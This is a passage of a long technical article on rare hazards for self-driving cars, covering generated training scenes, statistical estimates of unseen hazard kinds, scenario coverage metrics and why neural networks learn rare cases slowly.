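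For four of the six models tested, seeing a pedestrian raised the share of safe paths by about two percentage points at most. The two Alpamayo models reacted more. In the best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's share of safe paths rose by 36 points, but 62% of its paths were still unsafe. Unavoidable collisions do not explain these results, because excluding the cases where even hard braking would have failed barely changed the improvements.

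The Alpamayo models mostly mentioned the inserted pedestrians in their written reasoning and then failed to avoid them. This can be reconciled with the German test, where Alpamayo's planned paths were better than its stated actions, because mentioning a pedestrian is easier than stating the right manoeuvre, and emergency stops are a small part of ordinary driving data. The failures seem to come more from a lack of hard-braking examples than from a lack of knowledge about pedestrians.

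### Gains in simulation

If so, generated scenes that demonstrate hard braking should help, and in simulation they do. *OnCue* (2026) describes generated tests in which a hazard emerges from behind something. Adding such scenes to a planner's training cut collisions with the hidden hazard from 78.4% to 23.7%. But the planner also drove more slowly when there was no hazard, covering 58 metres in eight seconds instead of 71, and it hit other road users in 4.6% of the generated tests instead of 0.4%.

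The benefit also varies between planners. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two planners on the same generated near-collisions, and one then drove substantially better than the other in a simulation that responded to their actions. *OpenLongTail* (2026) also measures the effect of its generated data on driving in a simulator. A planner could do well in such tests by learning something about the simulator that isn't true of real roads.

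### Gains on real recordings and a real car

Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, recorded drives through motorway roadworks in Germany by day and by night, and built simulated roadworks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained two planners, UniAD and VAD, on the real recordings, the simulated ones or both, and tested them on real recordings held back from training. The table gives the share of test frames in which the planned path hit something.

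| Training data | UniAD, day | UniAD, night | VAD, day | VAD, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.14% | 2.19% | 1.87% | 2.16% |
| Simulated | 6.98% | 5.51% | 6.78% | 5.82% |
| Both | 1.17% | 1.65% | 1.09% | 1.78% |

Simulated roadworks were a poor substitute for real ones, but adding them to the real recordings cut collisions by 18–45%. All the real recordings come from one stretch of motorway, so the planners trained on them were tested at a site already in their training data. Xie and colleagues also tried their simulated cones, signs and barriers on American photographs of roadworks, where the task was only to recognise objects. The pattern was the same, with the better of two models scoring 5.65 with simulated images, 38.01 with real ones and 43.15 with both.

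Other results also favour mixing. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that adding simulated data to real data made three types of planner more robust, although its simulations put the car in unusual positions instead of adding unusual hazards. *M4World* (2026) added 500 generated clips of lorries hauling trees to 50,000 real clips. This substantially improved a detector's recall of such lorries, to 69.7%, without making it worse at ordinary detection.

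In ReactBench-AD, a short round of training on edited scenes taught one of the weaker models, ReCogDrive, to brake hard. The behaviour carried over to objects absent from the edited scenes and to fully real recordings, with little effect on normal driving. This is better evidence that generated examples can teach something general than the roadworks result is.

Only one of these experiments put the trained model in control of a real car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also used ReCogDrive. The researchers reconstructed street scenes from nuScenes in 3D and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. No human had driven through these altered scenes, so a rule-based program supplied the desired path, slowing down before the vehicle, braking when the pedestrian appeared and driving on once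 the way was clear. After each round of training, the researchers generated more scenes at the difficulty level where the model still failed most.

Every scene had a matching version without the pedestrian, and these versions were essential. When the researchers left them out, the model's collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but only because it braked almost everywhere.

The team then tested three versions on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian and no further training on real data. In the reactive simulation in the table, the car's actions affect what its sensors pick up next.

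| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in reactive simulation | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 1 of 5 |
| Trained on generated scenes | 43% | 4 of 5 |
| Trained further in reactive simulation | 86% | 2 of 5 |

The improvement from one safe passage to four is encouraging but could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five. The car's speed shows more clearly what changed. When the dummy appeared, the improved version was typically going 2.9 metres per second instead of 4.0, and had 3.6 seconds before reaching it instead of 1.9. It had mainly learned to slow down near a vehicle that could hide somebody. In the simulated scenes, it still braked weakly after the pedestrian appeared.

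The version that did best in simulation did little better than the original on the track, as the last row shows, which is a reason for caution about relying on simulation. Five runs are too few to rank the versions reliably. But Luo, Sheng and colleagues also had each version plan paths from camera images recorded on the track, and the collision-free rates were 0.781 for the original, 0.989 for the version trained on generated scenes and 0.645 for the one trained further. They suggest that the extra training improved the first step of each plan but made the later steps worse.

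### Checking a hazard that nobody has recorded

A generator is very unlikely to get the physics wrong for a well-understood hazard, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, but it might for stranger events. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that software set to make scenes dangerous can produce physically or behaviourally implausible ones, so better results on them may not reduce real risk. It adds that the field still lacks standard ways to measure realism or the effect on safety. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers have mostly judged generated driving video by image-quality scores rather than by its effect on planning.

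The checks that developers report are sensible but limited. Theodoridis and colleagues ran a standard object detector on their edited front-camera images, and it found the inserted object in 99.3% of them. Gu and colleagues compared their simulated pedestrians with real ones. The average acceleration was almost the same, at 2.90 metres per second squared against 2.96, but the simulated pedestrians moved about twice as fast, though some of them were meant to be running for a bus. Waymo says its most realistic and factual simulations are those made from real dashcam footage. This is plausible, but the method leaves out hazards that nobody has filmed.

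How realistic a generated scene needs to be depends on what the car should learn from it. A roughly accurate elephant is enough to teach a car to stop for anything large and solid in its lane. Floods need more realism because the right response depends on the water's depth, and a generator that renders deep water inaccurately could teach a car to drive into it.

The realism of the simulated sensor signals also matters. In the German roadworks, a camera-based detector trained only on simulated images scored 4.32 out of 100 by day, against 43.52 for one trained on real images. For lidar-based detectors, the scores were 18.37 and 79.40. CARLA's images look computer-made, and a model like Waymo's, which learned from real video, should generate better camera images. The quality of its lidar data for a tornado is less certain, because Genie's videos contain no lidar and Waymo's cars have presumably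 recorded no tornadoes.

All of these checks compare generated scenes with things people have already recorded, but the argument for generation is strongest for things they haven't. A developer could come closer to testing those cases by withholding real recordings of a rare hazard. Waymo, for instance, could leave every flood out of the generator's lidar training data, generate floods, and compare them with what its cars measured.

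## How much danger lies outside the list

Koopman imagines two worlds, one with 100 kinds of surprise and one with 100,000. An engineer could tell which one a fleet is driving in from how often the same surprises recur. With a log of the surprises, the engineer could also estimate how much the log is missing, without knowing what the missing hazards are.

Suppose that kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all the hazards a fleet meets. After $n$ encounters, the unseen mass is

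$$U_n=\sum_{i\ \text{not yet met}}p_i,$$

which is the probability that the next hazard will be of a kind not yet recorded. This is a share of encounters, not of kinds. A list can lack most kinds of hazard and still leave a small unseen mass, provided the missing kinds are rare enough even when added together. Multiplying the unseen mass by the number of hazards per mile gives the rate at which cars will run into something new.

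### Counting the kinds that turned up once

The usual estimate goes back to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German Enigma ciphers. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why this works, take one encounter out of the log at random and ask whether its kind appears anywhere in the rest. It doesn't if, and only if, that kind turned up exactly once. So $f_1/n$ is the share of encounters that would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. The algebra agrees. Kind $i$ turns up exactly once in $n$ independent encounters with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so the expected value of the estimate is

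$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

This is exactly the expected unseen mass after $n-1$ encounters, which for a long log is practically the same as after $n$.

Koopman's billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the expected number seen exactly once is 0.04, so the estimate is almost certainly zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 are expected to be seen exactly once, and the estimate is about 99%.

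Far fewer miles would be enough. Among 50 surprises there are 1,225 possible pairs. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, about 12 of those pairs would be of the same kind, but if there were 100,000 kinds, there would almost certainly be no such pair. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, which at Koopman's rate would mean about 200 surprises. The company could publish how many kinds of surprise its cars have met exactly once, and how many surprises they have met in total, without releasing any recordings.

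Kinds of hazard can be missing from a log even when the estimate is zero. A kind that makes up 0.1% of hazards has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 1,000 hazards. Several such kinds could easily be absent from a log in which every other kind appears many times.

### When rarity increases gradually

A power law is a common model for hazards of unequal rarity. It gives the $k$-th most common kind a probability proportional to $k^{-b}$, where the exponent $b$ is greater than 1. The closer $b$ is to 1, the more of the total probability falls on the rare kinds.

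After $n$ encounters, the log will probably contain the kinds whose probability is above roughly $1/n$. Those are the kinds up to a rank of about $n^{1/b}$. The unseen mass is what remains beyond that rank:

$$U_n\;\propto\;\int_{n^{1/b}}^{\infty}x^{-b}\,dx\;\propto\;n^{-(b-1)/b}.$$

To halve the unseen mass, a developer therefore needs $2^{b/(b-1)}$ times as many encounters.

| Exponent $b$ | Encounters needed to halve the unseen mass | Encounters needed to cut it tenfold |
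|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.25 | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

Under a power law, the unseen mass never stops shrinking, but it can shrink so slowly that progress has effectively stopped. At $b=2$, a fleet ten times as large cuts the unseen mass to about a third in the same time, which makes the fleet operators' optimism reasonable. At $b=1.25$, the larger fleet cuts it only to about 63%, which is slow enough that Koopman is right in practice.

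The share of hazard kinds recorded exactly once also gives a clue to $b$. In a long log that follows a power law, this share is about $1/b$, which is half at $b=2$ and four-fifths at $b=1.25$. But road hazards may not follow a power law, and this can't be checked from a log for hazards much rarer than those it contains.

### Sixty-four million draws

Software testers have tried these methods on a scale that no fleet could match. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats testing with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many semi-random inputs, as a search for species. Each input counts as a sampled animal, and the path the program takes when it runs on that input is the animal's species.

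In his main example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated unseen mass was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had dropped to 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library. Since a crash would count as a new species, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about errors in general.

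Böhme also shows that a more obvious measure, the time since the last discovery, performs badly. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about nine times rarer. The measure often jumped by several orders of magnitude within minutes. Koopman's suggestion to stop searching after a million miles without a new edge case relies on the same kind of measure. A developer would do better to count the kinds of edge case met exactly once.

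Estimating how many kinds exist is harder than estimating the unseen mass. Böhme uses a formula from ecology,

$$\hat S=S_n+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S_n$ is the number of kinds found so far and $f_2$ the number that turned up exactly twice. His figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimate was 5,408. So the total had been about a thousand too high and then about 200 too low. The difficulty is a basic one, because a world could contain a million extra kinds that are each so rare that they leave no trace in the log.

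### Discovery curves from driving

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds of hazard found against the number of encounters. Its slope at any point is, on average, the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next encounter will be with a kind not yet found. If the curve is still climbing steeply, kinds missing from the list make up a large share of encounters.

*Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019) applied the ecologists' methods to driving data from TNO, a Dutch research institute. Twenty people drove a fixed 46-kilometre route by day in dry weather. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 cells and counted each arrangement of up to six other vehicles as a class, which gives 2,510 possible classes. The 23,412 records contained 616 of these classes, 163 of them only once.

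The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass is then $163/23{,}412$, or about 0.7%. The same log therefore covers 25% of the possible classes and about 99% of what a car on that route will meet next. The 99% figure indicates how often a car will face a new arrangement, but someone worried about a particular arrangement needs to know whether it is among the 75% of classes missing from the log.

The log was missing most of the 2,510 classes that exist, and Celin's three estimates of the total were 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494. For arrangements of up to three vehicles, the log contained 294 of the 299 classes, and the estimates ranged from 295 to 307. The methods thus worked much better when few classes were missing.

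Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) give a full discovery curve in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*. They ran the CARLA simulator 100 times for five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles, and treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test. They cut the resulting 1,104 hours of driving into 113,767 segments and sorted them by features such as road type, weather and whether a pedestrian crossed.

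| Features used to define a class | Share of possible classes that appeared |
|---|---|
| Road, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Road, lanes and signs with other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

For roads and signs alone, the curve reached its maximum after 12,233 segments. With all features included, 3,702 classes never appeared. When Schallau and colleagues combined road features with other road users, just 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments.

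A curve from simulator data can flatten because the log contains everything or because the simulator cannot produce the rest. Schallau and colleagues found no segment in which a car overtook another at a red light, but CARLA's autopilot overtook in only 0.25% of segments on multi-lane roads, so the curve partly reflects how the autopilot drives. Both this curve and Celin's counts also describe ordinary traffic rather than hazards, and new classes in ordinary traffic are mostly new arrangements of the same few cars.

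### When to stop collecting

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, suppose that one type of scenario with probability $p$ is still missing and calculate how much driving would probably have revealed it. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of picture cards a collector will need to complete the set.

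If the known types are all much more common than the hypothetical one, the calculation is simple. A type with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $n$ is about $3/p$. A type that makes up one scenario in 1,000 needs about 3,000 samples, and one in 100,000 needs about 300,000. The simulations in the paper give nearly the same numbers. In one example, a database of 50,000 scenarios is large enough to rule out, with 99% confidence, a missing type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. To rule out a type ten times rarer, the developer would need about 513,000 scenarios.

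The rule is useful, but it covers each missing type separately. In Koopman's world of 100,000 equally rare types, no type is as common as 1 in 10,000, so it would be true from the start that no type that common is missing. Yet after 50,000 surprises, 61% of further surprises would still be of types not seen before. A developer who wants to know the combined risk of the missing types has to look at the unseen mass.

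Developers also need to know whether a database describes the driving data it came from. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes several measures for this and tries them on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. More than 200,000 scenarios were extracted from the recordings, in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in. One measure is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything that the ten categories describe.

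A developer can use a gap of this kind to decide where to look for missing categories without having to guess what they are. But de Gelder and colleagues point out that adding a single category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the coverage to 100%. Sorting all driving into "motorway" and "not motorway" would also give 100% coverage, but the result would be useless. Measures of this kind also can't reveal a hazard that the drone never filmed.

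### Counting combinations

Koopman's stop-sign examples involve ordinary things in unusual combinations, and engineers can count the combinations in a set of scenarios. For example, a developer might describe every scenario by 20 attributes, such as light, road surface and type of junction, each with five possible values.

Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs of attributes. Each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. The 1,140 sets of three attributes have 125 combinations each, or 142,500 in total. The number of complete descriptions is $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran one of them every second would take about three million years to run them all.

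A few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover all 4,750 pairs, because each scenario contains 190 of them. A few hundred can cover all the triples. This works in simulation, where a developer can choose the scenarios. Recorded driving keeps repeating the same common combinations, and the developer can't control when the rare ones appear.

De Gelder and colleagues include a measure of this type. They combined their ten categories with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane right", and found at least 12 scenarios for each of the 180 pairs. Motorway traffic evidently produces a wide range of combinations, at least of two features.

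A set of scenarios that covers every pair can still miss a danger that requires three things together. It could include workers near poles, poles with stop signs and workers near stop signs, but no worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Combination coverage also depends entirely on the list of attributes. If no attribute has "kangaroo" as a value, a developer can cover all 95 trillion combinations without including a kangaroo. Still, the measure doesn't require random sampling, and it gives the developer a definite list of what to add next.

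### Failures that come in degrees

Counting kinds of hazard uses only information about whether each kind occurred. A developer who can also measure how close a system came to failing has more information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict language model failures that are too rare to show up in testing.

A company might test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. A request that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one if somebody repeats it often enough. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each test request, the probability that it produces the dangerous answer. They take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate. If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the worst request in about $n$, they find that approximately

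$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

for constants $C$ and $k$ that they fit to the data. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces the answer once in $10^8$ tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in $10^4$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is once in $10^2$ tries for the worst request in 10,000 and once in 10 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests could have looked perfectly clean.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a range of test sizes, their forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case, but a test with no failures gives no forecast.

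*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a related calculation. If a share $q$ of requests carries a risk above some threshold, the chance that $n$ requests include at least one of these is $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one in a million and a million users each send one request, that chance is 63%.

These methods extrapolate along a known scale of danger, so somebody has to name the failure first. Jones and colleagues, for example, had to decide to look for instructions for making chlorine gas. A carmaker could extrapolate in the same way from near misses with pedestrians to collisions with them, but those near misses contain no information about manholes.

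### Urns, storms and severity

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the events in a log are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Real roads violate this assumption in several ways, most of which make the estimate too low.

One event often produces many records. If 40 cars pass the same flood, it appears in the log 40 times and isn't counted as a kind of hazard seen only once. The same happens when one car records ten images a second and the developer counts images instead of events. Celin's records came from drives along a single route, so his 0.7% is probably too low. Counting each storm or incident once removes much of the problem.

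A log also contains only the hazards that somebody noticed or, as at Waymo, that a filtering rule caught. If the missed hazards are mostly of unlisted kinds, as seems likely, unlisted kinds make up a larger share of all hazards than the log suggests.

The estimate does not work for a catalogue like Czarnecki's, where the number of recordings of a hazard doesn't show how often it happens. The growth of his list is also a poor guide to how often a car would meet an unlisted hazard. A fresh sample would be more informative. If a developer drew 300 hazards at random from a fleet's logs and found all of them in the catalogue, the developer could be 95% confident that unlisted kinds make up less than 1% of the hazards that fleet meets.

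An estimate of the unseen hazards applies only to the fleet that supplied the data, in those places and years. Hauer and colleagues write that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what is common in the mountains. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and they note that even a trial with real users cannot allow for changes over time. A forecast can fail abruptly when the source changes, as it did with Böhme's fuzzer, which builds new inputs from earlier successes, so its draws are not independent. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer was forecast to reach 71.7% of the library's code in the next five minutes, but it reached 83.3%.

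The estimate also counts encounters and ignores harm. In principle this is easy to fix. If $h_i$ is the harm that a car would do on meeting kind $i$ unprepared, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{met once}}h_i$$

estimates the harm per encounter from all the kinds not yet met, by the same argument as before. In practice the result can depend on a single event. Suppose that ten kinds turn up once in 1,000 encounters, that one of them would kill somebody and that the other nine are harmless. The estimate is then one death per 1,000 encounters. If the deadly kind had happened not to occur, the estimate would have been zero. It is the same problem as with the Powerball jackpot.

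### One kind or several

All these numbers depend on what counts as a kind. The unseen mass is zero after one encounter if every danger belongs to the single kind "hazard", and it stays at 100% if no two recordings ever count as the same kind. A developer could honestly report almost any figure in between by defining kinds more broadly or narrowly.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured this effect on the highD motorway recordings. They trained a neural network to sort the same scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories and applied the coupon-collector rule each time, assuming a missing category that accounts for 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The number of scenarios required was 3,853 with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenarios was therefore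 more than twice as large as necessary with 64 categories, but only about a third of the necessary size with 128.

They found no reliable measure for choosing the number of categories. Koopman's arithmetic requires defining a kind of hazard as whatever a single fix repairs. What a single fix repairs depends on the system, and a developer can get it wrong without noticing.

Medicine has the clearest examples. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and the lung may collapse. The model scored 0.87 for pneumothorax on the usual measure, the probability of ranking a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing would score 0.5,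 and a perfect model would score 1.

A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the patients whose pneumothorax it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set. The model scored 0.94 on those images and 0.77 on the ones without a drain, so it had apparently learned to look for the tube. Patients with a drain are already being treated and usually do well, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

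By any count of labels, this hazard was on the list and had plenty of examples. The unseen mass for the 14 conditions was zero. The danger lay inside an entry, between two subtypes that nobody had separated. Hip fractures gave a milder case, in which a model found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. (There were only 38 subtle fractures in the test set, so that figure is fairly uncertain.)

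Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification and compare three ways of finding it. Experts can list the subtypes in advance, but will miss those they don't think of. They can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. Or software can group the images by the model's internal representation and look for groups with many errors. This worked well for pneumothorax, since drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the groups did not usefully separate the known subtypes.

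*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information hospitals record about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that automatic grouping can fail because training encourages a network to ignore variations irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image. The network's internal representation may then no longer contain the difference that explains its errors.

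A hazard catalogue could have the same weakness if, for instance, it had 40 recordings of floods and nearly all showed shallow water. Annotations of light, weather and road surface, like those in Czarnecki's catalogue, let a developer check a model's results separately for night or for wet roads. The developer could do the same for water depth only if someone had thought to annotate it.

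## Why rare examples are learned slowly

A developer who notices that nearly all the floods in a catalogue are shallow can improve it by adding ten videos of deep ones, but the network may not improve right away. In each pass through the training data, the new videos supply a handful of adjustments to the network, among millions from ordinary driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that the ordinary adjustments can drown out the rare ones, and that the difficulty of learning grows much faster than the rarity of the examples.

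### Signal and noise

When a driving situation has several right answers, some error remains however well the model has learned it, and that error keeps changing the weights. If half of drivers behind a slow lorry overtake and half wait, each recording pushes the weights toward whichever action that driver took. These pushes cancel on average but not exactly, just as 1,000 coin flips rarely give exactly 500 heads. After $T$ training steps, the net push is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

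A rare situation with probability $p$ comes up about $pT$ times in those steps. If it has only one right answer, it pushes the relevant weight the same way every time, so its signal is proportional to $pT$. The noise is whatever the common situations leave over. Their random pushes spread across $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of values in the network's input, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. So

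$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The model learns the rare situation reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^{2}}.$$

A situation ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many steps. With $d=1{,}000$, a hazard that makes up one example in a million takes about a billion steps to learn, during which it appears about 1,000 times. A hazard at one in ten million takes about 100 billion steps and 10,000 appearances. Without the noise, both would need the same number of appearances, and the rarer one would take only ten times as many steps.

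The noise is an obstacle only for situations rarer than $1/d$, or one in 1,000 here. For anything more common, the formula gives a required number of appearances below one. Exploding manholes are much rarer than one in 1,000.

### From one hazard to the whole tail

Under the power law used earlier for hazards of unequal rarity, the $k$-th most common kind has a probability proportional to $k^{-b}$. After $T$ steps, the model has learned the kinds with a probability above roughly $1/\sqrt{dT}$, and its remaining error comes from the rarer ones. Adding up their probabilities gives an error proportional to

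$$T^{-(b-1)/(2b)}.$$

This exponent is half the one for the unseen mass, so if halving the unseen mass takes k times as many examples, halving the error takes k² times as many.

| Exponent $b$ | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the unseen mass | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{-0.25}$ | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 1.5 | $T^{-0.17}$ | 8 times as much | 64 times as much |
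| 1.25 | $T^{-0.1}$ | 32 times as much | 1,024 times as much |

If this is right, a fleet could record most hazards long before its network had learned them.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a very simple model that predicts the next word from the current one. The model is trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise and isolates the effect of the tail. A rare word is still slow to learn, because its effect on each weight update is proportional to its frequency. The error falls as $T^{-(b-1)/b}$, or $T^{-0.2}$ at $b=1.25$. Noise slows learning further by halving the exponent.

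### Where the figure of $10^{20}$ comes from

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their result with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how a model's error falls as its data or size grows. By their account, error under the "Chinchilla law" falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes $100^{10}=10^{20}$ times as much data. In their companion essay on Meteor, a ten-thousandfold cut takes $10^{40}$ times as much.

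Chinchilla is a language model, and the paper that introduced it, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), gives a different formula:

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $L$ is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one), $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has a data exponent of 0.37. The older *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) has exponents of only 0.095 for data and 0.076 for the number of weights.

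| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | about $10^{21}$ times as much |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | $10^{20}$ times as much |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 0.28 | about $10^{7}$ times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | about 300,000 times as much |

Much of the gap comes from the constant 1.69, a floor on the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor. In the Chinchilla formula, if the number of weights is unlimited and the data grow from a billion tokens to a trillion, the total error falls from 2.81 to 1.85, which looks like an exponent of 0.06. But the part above the floor falls from 1.12 to 0.16, about sevenfold, because the formula's unrounded exponent is 0.2849.

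Driving also has a floor on the average error, because there are several right answers. In the example that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse, a coin flip decides the label of 90% of the training examples, so the average error can never go below $0.9\ln 2$, or about 0.62. A developer who watches only the average error would see almost no progress even if the network were learning the rare cases quickly.

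A factor of 300,000 is still prohibitive for a company that already has a large fleet, so the argument still holds, though the correction weakens it. However, no such figure is reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, refitted four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the computing power needed to reach a given error differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146. An extrapolation by a factor of $10^{7}$, let alone $10^{20}$, is far more uncertain.

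It is also unclear whether heavy tails and noise explain the exponents of language models. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe $b=2$ as typical of natural language, but Kunstner and Bach put word frequencies close to $b=1$, where the formula predicts that error stops falling. An exponent of 0.28 would require $b$ to be about 2.3. Words may be the wrong unit, however. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes as popular the idea that scaling laws come from power laws in the data, but there are rival explanations. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. Their formula has no adjustable numbers and closely matched training runs on two collections of text.

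### What the calculation leaves out

The bound comes from a small artificial problem. A network with one hidden layer receives a single common kind of example 90% of the time and one of a very large number of rare examples the rest of the time. Each rare example has a fixed label, plus or minus one, which may be chosen at random, so knowing the label of one rare example does not help predict the label of another.

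A fix for one road hazard can carry over to others, which the artificial problem assumes never happens. For example, a car should stop for a sofa or a mattress in its lane. If 50 rare hazards push the same weights in the same direction, they act like one hazard that is 50 times as common, and the network needs 1/2,500 as many steps. Koopman's arithmetic also depends on how far fixes carry over.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua refer to "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which is too strong for what they derive. In their example each rare label is fixed, so a program that simply stored every example in a table would know the right answer after one appearance. The information is in the data. What the bound describes is how slowly one training method, stochastic gradient descent, extracts it. (The method adjusts the weights after each example or small batch.)

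Even for that method, the noise estimate may be too high, because it assumes that common examples disturb the weights for rare ones during all $T$ steps. In the finished network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, common examples don't activate the neurons for rare ones, and training doesn't adjust the weights leading into an inactive neuron. Once training had reached that state, the noise in those weights would stop growing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse than their bound.

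The choice of training method also matters. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, so that rare classes made up half the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam, a widely used method that sets the step size separately for each weight, made progress on both halves. Plain gradient descent did poorly because it has to use steps small enough for the most common class, and these are far too small for a class a thousand times rarer.

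Kunstner and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, which has both a long tail and many valid next words, and Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Adam was not an obvious remedy for random pushes, because it enlarges the noise in a weight's updates along with the signal. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that *Muon*, a newer method, does better still on rare classes. Adam's advantage is not universal, and Kunstner and Bach found that a simplified version of it scales worse than gradient descent when $b$ is above 1. Kunstner and colleagues measured only how well the models fitted their training data, and a network can fit a rare example without handling new examples like it.

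### Learning from a single example

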